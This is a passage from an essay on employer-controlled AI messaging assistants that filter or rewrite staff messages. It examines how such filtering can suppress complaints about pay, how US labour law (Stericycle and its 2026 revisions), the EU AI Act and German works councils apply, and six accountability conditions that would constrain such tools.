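A sender who gets a notice learns only about that one block. Suppose an assistant holds back 2% of all messages and 30% of those about pay. No single employee could detect the pattern, and each might conclude that they had phrased something badly. Amazon's staff could learn what was on the company's list from The Intercept, not from an official notice.

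Some employees can contest a filter through a union or works council, and a star engineer can threaten to leave. Others can complain only to the people who run the filter. Amazon's list would have blocked posts containing the words they would need, such as "grievance" and "harassment". Amazon's app was for praise, and employees had other ways to complain, but the same list would do much more damage on a company's main chat system.

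Critics of Pettit think the fourth premise is too demanding. Somebody could nearly always interfere with us, they argue, so our freedom should depend on how likely interference is. If they are right, a trustworthy employer takes very little freedom from the engineer. But even on their view, there is good reason to want checks on the controller. Interference can become more likely when managers leave, vendors release new models, or a company's interests change because its staff start to organise. Employees also can't judge how likely interference is if they can't see it happening.

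The argument therefore succeeds against hidden rewrites, silent filters and blocks that employees can't appeal, but it hardly applies to a suggestion tool that keeps no records. It doesn't prove that any particular block is wrong. Even if a filter stopped only real abuse for ten years, employees would still depend on the goodwill of whoever ran it, and more accurate detection wouldn't change that.

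#### "It's our network"

Employers can reply that they pay for the email and chat systems, and that an assistant just does faster what their managers already do when they edit reports, withhold announcements and tell people to rephrase things.

US law gives some weight to an employer's ownership of workplace technology. Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row* reports that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces most private-sector labour law, found that Tesla had acted lawfully in keeping a rule that restricted the use of its technology at a New York plant where employees were organising.

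A company may reasonably decide what its systems are for, and it can tell people not to sell concert tickets in the team channel. But if it changes what an engineer tells a colleague about payments, it is using the engineer's name, which it doesn't own, as well as its own network. The two colleagues also can't easily switch to another messaging system, because the company expects them to use this one for work.

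The comparison with managers is stronger, since managers do suppress things that others need to know. But when a manager rewrites a report, its author can usually find out who did it and object, which they can't do if an assistant rewrites it silently.

### Civility rules under US labour law

US law protects some workplace complaints even when the people making them have no union. According to the NLRB's *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules*, private-sector employees have the right to join together to improve their wages, benefits and working conditions. The engineer's message probably isn't covered, because it is one person's complaint about a colleague's work. A message like "We've all been covering for untested merges, so let's ask for another person on call" probably would be. Both could sound equally annoyed, so tone doesn't reliably show which messages the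 law protects.

Employees can make protected complaints in ordinary chat. The NLRB (2026) summarised a case in which an employer fired an employee who had made and shared a spreadsheet of salaries. The employer later fired three others over online chats about the spreadsheet, their working conditions and their frustration at the first dismissal. A court upheld the Board's finding that the first dismissal was unlawful.

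A civility rule can break the law without mentioning pay or unions. Since its *Stericycle* decision of August 2023, the Board has tested workplace rules in two steps:

1. The Board's General Counsel, who prosecutes cases, must prove that the rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from exercising their rights. If so, the Board presumes that the rule is unlawful.
2. The employer can defend the rule by proving that it serves a legitimate and substantial business interest, and that a narrower rule wouldn't serve that interest.

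SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, gives the example of a rule against negative comments about the company, which could discourage workers from discussing pay. Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Adopts New Standard for Assessing Facial Lawfulness of Employer Work Rules* (2023) notes that the employer's reasons for the rule are "immaterial" at the first step of the test. At that step, it wouldn't have mattered whether Amazon listed "pay raise" out of hostility to unions or too much caution.

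The second step is hard for employers. Tom Luetkemeyer, a lawyer quoted by SHRM in April 2026, said it is "extremely difficult to prevail" on it. Suppose a company blocks both slurs and "pay raise", and defends its list as protection against harassment. Preventing harassment is a legitimate interest, but blocking only the slurs would serve it just as well, so the company should lose.

An instruction to "keep all messages professional" is harder to judge. Employees can't know in advance what the assistant will block, and might reasonably fear that the instruction covers complaints about pay. The employer has a better defence if the assistant only makes private suggestions, because that is a milder way to pursue the same aim. However, the Board developed the test for written rules and may treat software differently.

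#### The 2026 changes

*Stericycle* may not last. In March 2026, the General Counsel, Crystal Carey, told regional offices to bring fewer cases against rules that might discourage workers if there was no evidence that anyone had enforced the rules or that they had affected employees. *NLRB Memo Signals Shift in Workplace Rule Enforcement* (Teachout, 2026) reports that explicit bans on core rights, such as discussing wages, remained a high priority. A filter that blocked "pay raise" would therefore still be risky for an employer, while a vague instruction about professionalism would be less likely to lead to prosecution.

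In August, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026) listed a case against Honeywell in which the General Counsel was arguing that the Board should overturn *Stericycle*. Regional offices were to keep applying existing law in the meantime. The Board had just gained a third Republican member, which gave the majority the three votes it needs to reverse precedents (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

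The Board has since changed its approach to outbursts. Under a 2023 decision, it considered how serious an employee's misconduct was and the context in which it happened, as the NLRB's *Board Returns to Traditional Standards for Evaluating Employee Misconduct* explains. On 23 September 2026, in *Lion Elastomers*, the Board returned to a 2020 standard that gives employers more freedom. An employer may punish someone for swearing at a supervisor while complaining about pay, provided it would have punished the same language in any other conversation. Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* notes that the Board relied on procedural findings, so its view of outbursts remains somewhat uncertain.

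This ruling makes an assistant's records more important. An employer could cite a flag as evidence that a complaint was abusive. But Nutter's *NLRB Reinstates General Motors Standard for Misconduct During Protected Activity* (2026) warns employers that inconsistent enforcement would suggest that their stated reason for punishing an employee is a pretext. The same records might show that the assistant flagged forty people for one swear word, and that the company punished only the one who mentioned pay. That employee can use the records to argue pretext only if somebody outside management can see them.

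### Emotion recognition and works councils in Europe

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices apply that limit to the workplace ban. Under the guidelines, the ban covers software that infers emotion from how a person types, but not tone detection based on the content of a text.

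So an assistant may tell an employer that the engineer's message reads as angry, but not that the engineer hit the keys angrily. If the engineer records a voice message, the assistant may assess the transcript but not the tone of voice. This distinction is odd, because the employer learns much the same thing either way, and the tests on dialect gave little reason to trust software that detects anger in text. The ban itself doesn't mention biometric data, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret it more broadly than the Commission does.

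German employees have stronger protection if they have elected a works council, a body that represents staff to the employer. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed" to include any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An assistant that records whose messages it flagged would almost certainly qualify. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

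The council's right has limits. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court let an employer keep allowing staff to use ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser. The employer couldn't see what staff did there, so it gained no new way to monitor them. An engineer who privately asks a chatbot to soften a message would be in a similar position and would need the council's protection less.

A German works council can examine an assistant before anyone switches it on. The American test usually starts when an employee files a charge, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know the rule exists. But neither system would help the engineer much if the assistant altered only the warning about Friday. US labour law doesn't protect the warning just because it is true and urgent, and many German workplaces have no works council.

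### Making the controller answerable

Six conditions would make it much harder for whoever controls an assistant to misuse it, or to misuse it unnoticed. Some are mainly up to the vendor, which knows how the system works, and others are mainly up to the deployer, which knows the workplace.

| Condition | Failure it prevents | Vendor's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | A filter for insults grows to cover complaints | Explain in plain language what each setting does | Publish its settings and who approved them |
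| Logs that affected workers can see | A message changes or disappears without a trace | Build a log that administrators can't switch off | Let employees see entries about their own messages |
| Appeal to a person | A mistake stands because only software has checked it | Let a reviewer release a message immediately | Appoint a reviewer whom the message doesn't criticise |
| Outside audit | A bias stays hidden because each employee sees only a few cases | Give auditors access for testing | Pay for the audit and publish the results |
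| Notice of vendor changes | An update makes the same setting stop different messages | Announce changes early and allow time for tests | Test the new version and tell staff |
| A channel the assistant doesn't touch | The filter blocks complaints about the filter | Make exemptions possible and visible | Provide the channel and tell everyone about it |

Publishing Amazon's list might have been enough to stop it, since few companies would want their staff to see "pay raise" listed with swear words. An employer worried that staff will word messages to get around published rules can deal directly with anyone who evades a ban on slurs. It can also publish the category "racial slurs" without printing every word.

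Logs are harder to get right because a complete record of harsh messages would be a powerful surveillance tool. The log should cover only blocks, delays and changes the sender didn't approve, not suggestions the sender ignored. The entry for the engineer's message could give the time, the rule and the exact words the assistant changed. The engineer and the colleague should be able to read it, but their manager shouldn't get a weekly list of people who sent harsh messages.

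Reviewers should be able to correct the assistant's rules as well as release individual messages. Otherwise, if the assistant stops a message for saying "I'm concerned" and a reviewer releases it, the same rule will stop the next person who writes that. Appeals, like held messages, need a short time limit.

An auditor can look for patterns that no employee or reviewer would notice. For example, the auditor could send the assistant 100 complaints about parking and 100 about pay, identical except for the subject. If the assistant held back 4 of the parking complaints and 31 of the pay complaints, it would be responding to the subject and not to the tone. An auditor chosen by the employer may be reluctant to embarrass it, so employees or their representatives should have a say in the choice.

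Vendor updates can undo all of this work. A deployer may test an assistant carefully in March and by June be running a different model under the same name and settings. If a team has marked fifty sample messages as acceptable or unacceptable, the deployer can run them through the new version before anyone relies on it, but only if the vendor announces the update in time.

The untouched channel has to reach somebody with the power to act, such as a union representative, a safety officer or an outside ombudsman. It also has to accept ordinary warnings as well as formal complaints. The engineer shouldn't have to accuse anyone of misconduct to tell the person in charge of Friday's release that payments will stop working.

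When something goes wrong, the vendor and the deployer can each blame the other. Facebook could have said that its customers chose which topics to block, and a customer could have said that it was only using a feature Facebook had recommended. Dividing the duties in advance makes it harder to shift the blame. A vendor can't know whether "unity" is a union slogan or, at a games company, the name of a piece of software, so the deployer has to be responsible for the words it adds to the blocklist. But only the vendor can decide whether the product allows secret blocking. A vendor that offers it, or demonstrates it using "unionize" as the blocked word, shares responsibility for what customers predictably do with it.

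Even an employer that meets all six conditions could withdraw them next month, so its employees still depend on its goodwill, much as the slave in Pettit's example depends on the kindly master's. A works agreement, a union contract or a law gives them more security, because the employer can't cancel it alone. An employer can also reduce what it has to answer for by limiting the assistant to suggestions and letting the engineer switch it off, knowing that nobody records the choice. The engineer still needs to know what the assistant does and when it changes, but there are no blocked messages to appeal.
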